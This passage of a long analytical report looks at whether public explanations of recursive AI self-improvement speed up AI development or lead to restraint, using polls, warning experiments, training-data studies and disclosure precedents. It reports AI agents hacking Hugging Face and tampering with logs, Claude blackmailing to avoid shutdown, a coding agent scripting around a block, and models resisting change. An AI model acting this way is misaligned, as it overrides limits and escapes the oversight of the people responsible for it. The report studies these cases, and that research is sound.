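These motives are independent of any one publication, but not of the warnings as a whole. Clune's argument from inevitability is almost the same as the one in Altman's 2015 email. Transformer reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them, then went on to build frontier models themselves. In each case, people accepted that the technology was dangerous but didn't believe anyone could stop it. This is the most convincing explanation of how warnings may have sped up AI, and it fits the cases better than the idea that greedy outsiders read a warning and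 noticed only the potential rewards. But it depends on taking the founders at their word, and "somebody will build it, so it had better be me" is a convenient belief for someone who wants to build it. And if others really would have taken the builders' place, their decision changed who built the technology more than when it arrived.

### What a convincing test would need

The most direct evidence would be private documents from before and after a publication. A board paper or investment memo might show that a company had no plan to automate its research, read an explanation of how to do so, and changed its mind because of it. Al-Zawahiri's memorandum is evidence of this kind, and lawsuits occasionally make similar documents from AI companies public. A fair search would also have to include organisations that read the same explanation and did nothing, which lawsuits and histories rarely cover.

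There may be enough startups for a numerical comparison. A researcher could count seed rounds for companies working on self-improving AI before and after June 2026, and compare them with rounds for other AI companies. Suppose the first group went from 10 rounds to 15 and the second from 200 to 300. Both grew by half, so there would be no sign that Anthropic's text had made a difference. Counting rounds would be better than adding up dollars, since a single $650 million deal could dominate the total. The researcher would also have to leave out the first few months, because investors negotiate deals long before announcing them. Any difference between the groups could still have another cause, since they might already have been growing at different rates, or a technical breakthrough that same summer might have made self-improving AI more attractive.

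The study of mass shootings that used distant earthquakes suggests a way to avoid that problem. Some explanations of recursive self-improvement come out on quiet news days, and others come out when a disaster or an election fills the news. If funding or official interest rose more after the explanations published on quiet days, publicity would be the likely reason. This comparison needs many explanations of similar quality, and so far there have been only a handful.

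An experiment could provide better evidence about investors and officials. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred of them to read about the danger of recursive AI acceleration, its commercial rewards, both, or something unrelated, and then record whether they met with startups, bought shares or requested briefings over the next year. These actions would be more informative than answers to a questionnaire. Using texts that are already public would keep the added risk small. The experiment would test the effect of emphasising different parts of the subject, a choice explainers face more often than whether to mention it at all.

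None of these methods would work well for the frontier developers, because there are too few of them to compare and they follow one another's publications closely. If publicity brought their plans forward by two or three months, researchers could detect it only from the developers' own records.

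## Whether public explanation has led to restraint

Nobody has yet randomly assigned investors or officials to read about recursive AI acceleration, but researchers have run similar experiments on ordinary citizens and found that a warning can make them more worried. Restraint takes much more than worry, since a government can share the public's concern, and even announce that people must stay in control of AI, without passing a law that restricts developers. There was plenty of concern and a fair amount of stated policy in 2026, but the political responses to that year's explanations have so far put no binding limit on automated AI research.

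### Experiments with warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The three online experiments took place between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, that warned of catastrophe, described present harms such as bias, or praised AI's benefits. A control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

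Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, and found that it mostly didn't. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether institutions get distracted. A regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between dangers even if citizens can worry about all of them.

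Longer explanations may move people more, but the evidence is weaker. In a pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that superintelligence could cause extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

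The audience had chosen to hear the case that AI could kill everyone, so it was not typical. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room are missing from the results, there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to an hour of argument may feel some pressure to agree with it. Still, newcomers and experts reacted differently. If officials and investors follow the same pattern, whoever explains the idea to them first will have more influence than anyone who explains it later.

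Very few experiments have tested race framing. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American opinion, researchers first told all participants that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, in a version quoting either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking, who appealed to the good of all people. Only the Musk version had a clear effect, a 27% drop in agreement that the country should invest more in military AI.

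The experiment couldn't measure how news of a race affects people who haven't heard it, because even the control group had just read that a race was starting. Race framing may therefore still work on the public. Oddly, only one of the Musk and Hawking messages worked, though they made much the same argument. Newer tests are too small to settle the question. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment on 42 members of an online chat group, about half of whom first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. Two similar tests, on 79 Americans altogether, found no significant change in support for international cooperation.

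None of these researchers set out to test an explanation of automated AI research, so its particular effect on the public is unknown.

### A warning compared with an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

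The message-testing firm Engagious happened to be running a study at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups. In late July, the moderators argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced those warnings with the Hugging Face story, and people who might have dismissed the danger as science fiction began to take it seriously.

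This evidence is only suggestive, because Engagious did not assign people to the two versions at random, changed other parts of the script as well, and was looking for a persuasive case for regulation. But most participants had not heard about the hack until the moderators described it. Apparently someone has to explain an incident before it can affect public opinion, and people believe an explanation more easily when there has been an incident. This makes it hard to attribute a change in policy to either one alone.

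More surprisingly, participants in the first round supported six proposed rules, including mandatory reporting of incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that is true more widely, campaigners may not need to explain the feedback loop to win support for rules that would slow it.

### What polls show

American opinion on the pace of AI changed little during 2026, which suggests that the year's explanations did not make people much keener to slow AI down. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, after Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and the news explainers, 64% said it was developing too fast in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing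 too fast* (2026). The two polls are not perfectly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure and almost none of AP-NORC's were.

Two Quinnipiac polls on harm from AI show the same pattern. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September it was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Concern had risen before most of the public explanations appeared, and then changed little. The explanations may have sustained concern that would otherwise have faded, but nobody can tell from these polls.

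People seem to have other reasons for their concern. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that few Americans expected AI as good as human experts to lead quickly to superhuman AI, yet nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Quinnipiac also found more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%).

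The share of people who want to stop AI depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute asked about the same temporary ban twice (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News question that mentioned foreign competition.

| Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
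| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | Ban 21%, standards 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | Do you agree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | Agree 82%, disagree 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four options on the pace of AI is closest to your view? | Stop until its safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
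| Fox News, reported by Balara | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Carefully about 80%, rapidly about 20% |

Using the same survey, a campaigner could therefore say truthfully that 63% of voters favour a ban, and an opponent could say that 21% do. The 82% is probably the least informative figure in the table, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements if they don't have to give anything up. The answers suggest that most Americans want rules that would slow AI and would accept a ban mainly if the alternative were no rules at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Opposition is stronger when the question is about superintelligence. Just before the midterm elections, Mousicos' *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026)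 reported that over half of voters opposed companies building it at all.

Poll results on China also depend on wording. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, most Americans also said it was crucial for their country to lead. RAND had people rate the importance of leadership from 0 to 10, which doesn't force them to weigh it against safety. Change Research's forced choice is probably a better guide to what voters would accept in a real dispute.

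### How warnings might backfire

In 2023, after hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement on extinction risk, a supporter of AI safety warned colleagues that their publicity might have succeeded too soon. The writer thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 the alarm would look silly and the politicians who had backed it would be embarrassed, just as the danger was becoming real. The writer recommended admitting openly that nobody knew the timing, and working with people concerned about present harms, who were likely to look right first.

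One reader replied that AI would keep advancing so visibly that few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Another doubted this, expecting the public to see years of benefits without a catastrophe and conclude that the warnings had been false alarms. So far the first reader has been closer to right, since Americans became more worried between 2025 and 2026. But 2028 has not arrived, and the *AI 2027* forecasters have already had to move their dates back once. If a predicted date proves wrong, people could still dismiss the whole warning, even if the rest of it is correct.

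*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction fail for psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and find it hard to engage with anything they can't relate to their own lives. Misjudging exponential growth is a particular problem for anyone explaining recursive self-improvement.

People who received the warnings became more worried on average, so the experiments don't show a simple backfire. But neither study could detect whether people were avoiding the subject. Hoes and Gilardi showed headlines to people who had signed up to answer questions, and Kestin and Soares surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event about extinction. Someone avoiding the subject would scroll past the headline or stay at home. The studies also couldn't detect fatigue, because neither tested the effect of repeated warnings.

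Disbelief may depend on who is speaking. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and the conservatives in Engagious's groups were unmoved by those leaders' warnings. This is a problem because the companies publish the most detailed explanations of automated AI research and have most of the evidence.

Public opinion on AI shows some signs of partisan polarisation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By September 2026, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, but Democrats seem to have gone from the more trusting party to the more worried one.

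Democrats and Republicans barely differ on keeping AI under control. The AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. They differ more about rivalry with other countries. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it is important for the United States to be the leader in AI. An explanation that focuses on China is therefore more likely to split the public than one about keeping people in charge.

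### Proposals for governments

Chan and colleagues published the most detailed proposals of the year in September. They first want governments to see what is happening. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover the AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to measure. The proposals include standard reports from companies to governments and auditors on how much research AI performs, how quickly algorithms are improving, how companies divide spending between people and computing power, and how they oversee their internal systems. Independent evaluators could also test a system before a company uses it internally, or work inside the company as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

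Their second aim is being able to slow the process. Governments could set conditions for continued development, or limit how much capabilities increase in a given period. They could also prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres and to verify that other countries are keeping an agreement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such powers are open to abuse, for example by a government that slows every company except one it favours.

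The third is to prepare society in case an explosion happens anyway, with emergency plans, better medical defences against AI-designed diseases, and legal safeguards on the government's own use of AI. These can take years to set up, so the authors want the work to start before there is proof that they are needed.

The first two sets of proposals would impose binding limits if adopted in full. So far there is mostly a voluntary version of the first set, consisting of the companies' own figures and METR's assessment, and companies can stop volunteering information.

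Even if a government adopted the proposals, it would be hard to credit the explanation alone, because the incidents reported alongside it could also have influenced officials. Chan and colleagues use the Hugging Face hack as evidence that people could lose control. Olson's (2026) Axios article about the paper, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most with no known harm, in which their models had taken questionable steps.

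### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 a group of prominent people published a statement condemning Anthropic and calling on others to "reject its reckless bid for technological dominance". Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists signatories including a co-founder of xAI, a co-founder of Hugging Face and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The institute's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, also signed. Aguirre wants Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to press for a law requiring its competitors to stop too.

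The influence of explanation is unusually easy to trace here, because the institute builds its case on material that Anthropic published or allowed others to publish. It cites *When AI builds itself*, METR's assessment, Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and the company's share prospectus, in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. The Hugging Face hack can hardly explain why the critics chose Anthropic, since those agents belonged to OpenAI. Anthropic's upcoming share sale and its February decision to drop a promise to pause unsafe development probably explain some of the timing and the anger.

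Signing a statement does not oblige anyone, including Anthropic, to do anything. The signatories may not agree on restraint, since The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The episode could also discourage openness, because critics used Anthropic's disclosures against it and another company might conclude that it is safer to publish less.

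### Governments and voters

Twelve days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that a tipping point might be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. This describes recursive self-improvement, so someone had evidently explained the idea to the government. His warning doesn't show which explanation mattered, or whether he would have acted without the year's incidents. Britain plans to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. But Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September, so the policy is not yet binding.

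The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. The American treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement after the talks. The two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so incidents were at least one of their concerns.

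Restraint between the United States and China requires both sides to believe in the danger, as in the earlier game, but nearly all the polling is American. In one older survey of students at elite Chinese universities, 43% opposed a pause on large AI systems and 35% supported one. In Washington, the argument that the country is in a race with China still persuades officials, whatever voters tell pollsters. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer that if you "attach the word China to anything", you can get it done.

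AI was newly prominent in the American midterm elections that month, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. But the law firm WilmerHale reported that candidates campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Voters can care about these present harms without having heard of an intelligence explosion. A post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favoured safety rules had done well. It also said that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign any such law, and he has resisted slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

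## Whether AI systems learn the behaviour from the text

Finally, an explanation could affect the outcome by becoming AI training data. A model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving their overseers might learn to do the same. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Researchers now call the effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. Turner described it as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Experiments have since shown that it can happen in small models, but the evidence from larger ones is mixed.

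### How training could pass on the behaviour

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, mostly web pages. Predicting well requires some knowledge of how different characters, including AI systems, speak and act. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Some developers add a shorter stage between the two, called midtraining, that uses carefully chosen documents.

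When a developer first tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model already has expectations about how an AI assistant would behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this the alignment prior, the range of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on when it plays a particular role.

Post-training can override these expectations, since developers directly reward honest and helpful answers. But developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Designing a successor with little supervision is a highly unfamiliar situation. Tice and colleagues wrote a test question about it, based on a passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 works out how to align the next model, Agent-5, to itself. They ask the model whether it would build a successor that follows the developers'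 goals or one that secretly keeps the model's own.

### The pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by commercial standards. They trained each version on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and material such as stories about evil robots, which together made up about 9% of the text. For the other two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, were about an AI in a difficult situation, which did the wrong thing in one version's documents and the right thing in the other's.

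The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions with two possible answers. The misaligned answer always offered something useful to an AI with its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned answers, situations in the documents | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
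|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement after removing text is the best evidence that what people write about AI affects models. But the filter removed most writing about AI, alarming or not, so the result can't show which kind caused the harm.

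The extra documents about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret. The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, but this was partly like revising for an exam, with about 2,800 documents for each question they covered. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is more convincing.

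All four versions then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on ordinary text still gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version that had read about well-behaved AI. Even the version with extra documents about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. Nobody has a good explanation of why the timing of the text matters as well as its message.

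### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports testing the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents showed no consistent difference, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the models could cheat or hide what they were doing, the three averages did not differ significantly.

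This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect, because the documents' influence mostly disappeared even though the later training did not target misalignment. OpenAI cautions that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or may have come too late in training.

Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about its own models. In 2025 it found that Claude 4 models, and other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in safety training, which was mostly conversations and didn't prepare Claude to use tools on its own. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

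Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers believe the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

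The experiments don't show that frightening stories about AI caused the blackmail. Good stories might reduce blackmail whatever its cause, and Kutasov and colleagues did not retrain Claude without the frightening stories to see whether the blackmail stopped. They also found that training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked better, though the conversations had nothing to do with stories about AI. It reduced blackmail and similar behaviour almost to zero. Fixing gaps in safety training therefore looks more useful than changing the stories, even if old stories influence how a model behaves where its training has gaps.

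Results at Google were similar but weaker. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports that documents about a well-behaved Gemini improved Gemini 3 Flash on most but not all safety tests, while example conversations helped on every test. The team had first spent weeks getting no benefit from the documents and often damaging the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could recite the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

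Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* how easily later training can override what a model has read. They trained their largest model, with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign trading crews according to a fairness charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples where the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% if 164 of the training examples favoured the cheaper crew over the charter, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

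The same thing happened in reverse. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 contrary examples reduced that to 46%. If this holds for commercial models, frightening essays probably matter much less than the behaviour companies reward, but so, unfortunately, do reassuring stories.

Rewards can also produce misalignment without any influence from fiction. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects that training AI systems to succeed at hard tasks will make them treat rules as obstacles. It gives the example of a coding agent that was told not to edit a file and, when its access was cut off, wrote a script to get around the block. Better stories may do little to prevent this. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model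 from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not prevent the broader misalignment that can follow once a model has learned to cheat.

### A few essays beside a whole culture

AI Futures Project also calls anything its members write "a drop in the ocean", since models are already trained on thousands of stories about good and bad AI and millions about good and bad people. The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the number of existing stories supports it. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, likewise worries about thousands of novels, film scripts and other stories rather than any particular one.

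Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about badly behaved AI to the training data, equivalent to 55,000 book-length essays of roughly 100,000 tokens each. Before post-training, this raised the share of misaligned answers by six percentage points on one set of questions and did not raise it on the other. A single essay would have an effect far too small to measure, unless other people copied and discussed it on an enormous scale.

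However, total word counts may understate the influence of writing on a narrow subject. Old robot stories rarely describe an AI system running training experiments inside a company, so *AI 2027* and similar texts make up a larger share of the training data about that situation. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) observes that the chatbots in training data are overwhelmingly well behaved, while discussions of future superintelligence focus on misalignment. It predicts that the evidence about existing systems will matter more for the next generation if progress is gradual. Progress would not be gradual in an intelligence explosion, so a model might have little to learn from except the forecasts. This is a reasonable worry, but none of these experiments tested it.

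Texts that name a real model may also have more influence. An expert consulted by AI Futures Project was more concerned about these texts because a later model might identify with the one described. The group also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which Claude cheated more after training on invented documents that said Claude often cheats, although ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. If the expert is right, a company's report on Claude's misbehaviour during AI research needs more care than an essay about the fictional Agent-4.

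### What it could change

Learning the behaviour from the text would mainly affect how safely companies automate AI research, not whether or when they do it. If an AI system doing this research hid its mistakes or trained its successor to share its preferences, it would undermine the checks people rely on when they can't read all of its work.

Even a model's description of itself can affect what it says about successors. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on statements about what they are. Some of these models then objected more often to being changed and approved more often of copying themselves. A self-description can have such effects without including any goals. The training also changed what these models said about how to set up a successor. These were answers to hypothetical choices, so they don't show what a model would do with access to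 a real training run.

AI systems already write some of the text used to train other AI systems. Claude wrote the ethical advice that Kutasov and colleagues used for training, then rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of tests with the rewriting and 19% without it. A well-behaved model can therefore help to improve another, and a badly behaved one could presumably make another worse. It would have far more influence than an essayist, because the developer would deliberately put its writing into the training data.

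### Filtering, marking and adding text

Filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned answers in the small models and barely changed their scores on tests of general ability. But a model that knows nothing about misalignment would be less useful to people who study misalignment or want to understand its risks. Tice and colleagues see a better case for removing particular material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model tell when it is being watched. Developers could also have an AI system look for harmful examples before training begins. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the examples such a system flagged usually improved answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear.

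**Marking text for exclusion** would let people read an explanation while asking AI developers not to train on it. Website owners can also try to block the programs that collect training data. One commenter on Turner's essay urged them to do this but admitted that no method is foolproof. Another doubted that self-censorship would make any difference among trillions of tokens. Quotations and news reports would lack the marking, and it works only if developers respect it. But it takes a writer little effort and leaves the text available to human readers, so it is a much better precaution than silence. AI Futures Project would rather have companies clean their own training data than ask everyone else to stop discussing misalignment.

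Adding text about well-behaved AI had the largest benefit in the small models, but it lowered average ability by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues found that adding the text late in pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a company could try it without starting again. The larger tests suggest that it should supplement good post-training and can't replace it.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a more speculative objection. A very capable model might recognise the documents as fabricated, conclude that its makers had tried to mislead it, and come to distrust them. A reply to the essay points out that there is no experimental evidence for this, and that developers could tell the model that the documents are synthetic and explain what they are for. That would be easy and honest, but the reply does not test whether the documents would work as well if the model knew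 this.

Companies can add examples of AI behaving well to the training data without asking anyone to write less about the dangers. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model that did best had been trained on the same alarming web text as the ordinary one.

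## What norms for explaining a capability pathway could look like

Nobody can filter what human readers see the way AI developers can filter training data, so a writer who worries about what builders might do with an explanation has to decide what to include before publishing it. Nuclear physicists, security engineers, biologists and one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of AI have all written rules for making that decision.

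### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, American newspapers began printing material from Smyth's official history of the bomb project, known as the Smyth Report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it the year before, and President Truman approved its release. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) points out that Smyth and Groves had different purposes. Smyth wrote that "the ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens", who could act wisely only if they were informed. In his foreword, Groves threatened anyone who disclosed more with penalties under the Espionage Act. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, and according to Wellerstein's *The Smyth Report* (2017), Groves thought it better to release some information and set a firm boundary than to try to keep everything secret and suffer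 constant leaks.

In spring 1945 Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman agreed on a test for each piece of information. It had to help people understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Competent scientists already knew it.
- They could deduce it from what they knew, plus the news that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making atomic bombs.
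- A group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The test's main strength is its focus on how much a rival would gain from publication, which is more useful to consider than whether a subject is dangerous. Its weakness was that Groves worried about details and thought the broad outline would soon be in the newspapers anyway. The Soviet Union printed about 30,000 copies of the report in Russian within six months, and its scientists consulted it when they ran into obstacles. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, later called the report invaluable to any country starting atomic work because it showed which lines of research could succeed. He still thought publishing it was wise, since complete silence would have led to leaks. The Soviet project was already under way and had excellent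 spies, so nobody can say how much time the report saved it.

Groves also tried to retract a published detail. The first edition included a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, where the United States made plutonium, and the next edition left it out. The Soviet translators noticed the omission, which gave them reason to think the sentence was important, and they printed it.

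The rules also misled the public through omission. Basic physics was the easiest part to release, so the report has little about the chemists, metallurgists and engineers who did much of the work. Wellerstein, drawing on a dissertation by the historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, thinks physicists' natural interest in their own field also contributed. Later histories copied the emphasis on physics. An account of recursive self-improvement that includes the feedback loop but omits the engineering could similarly persuade readers that a clever idea is enough, and so mislead them about which companies or countries could build such a system.

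### Deadlines for software flaws

People who find a flaw in a widely used program face a similar choice on a smaller scale, because both users and criminals would like to know about it. For more than a decade, Google's researchers told the program's maker privately and let the maker choose when to publish. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), a Google team that searches for such flaws. The team therefore set a 90-day deadline, after which it would publish the details whether or not a fix was ready. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. That figure has no comparison group, and some makers seem to have prioritized Project Zero's reports over those without a deadline. But the deadline meant that the decision no longer rested with the makers, who had the most to gain from silence.

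Project Zero also distinguishes between announcing a flaw and explaining it. Since 2025 it has tried announcing which product has a flaw within a week of reporting it, while keeping the technical description private. The team considers the announcement nearly useless to attackers, because everyone knows that complex software has flaws. News that a competitor has doubled the pace of its research is more informative, so withholding only the explanation is less reassuring for AI.

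*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* provides some evidence on what the details add. It compares security flaws that were published in full with flaws whose details stayed restricted. Full disclosure brought attacks earlier and spread them to more targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks. The comparison is observational, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways. It is still the closest thing to a measurement of the effect of withholding a method, which was mainly to delay attacks.

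That gain is shrinking. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero's deadline would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, because AI now helps attackers find the same flaws independently and work out a flaw from its fix almost at once. Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it was cutting its own period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for much the same reasons. If automated researchers at several AI companies start making the same discoveries within weeks of each other, keeping research methods private will gain less time too. It should still gain more time than withholding software flaws does, since anyone can inspect a public program, whereas testing a training method takes scarce computing power.

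Even a published deadline can slip. Anthropic admitted that it had missed its own deadline for publishing some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Its new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows extensions for progress towards a fix, complex repairs and any "compelling security-related reason". Silvanovich has instead dropped most special cases, partly because negotiating them had become unmanageable. Having few exceptions makes a rule cruder, but it lets outsiders tell when someone breaks it.

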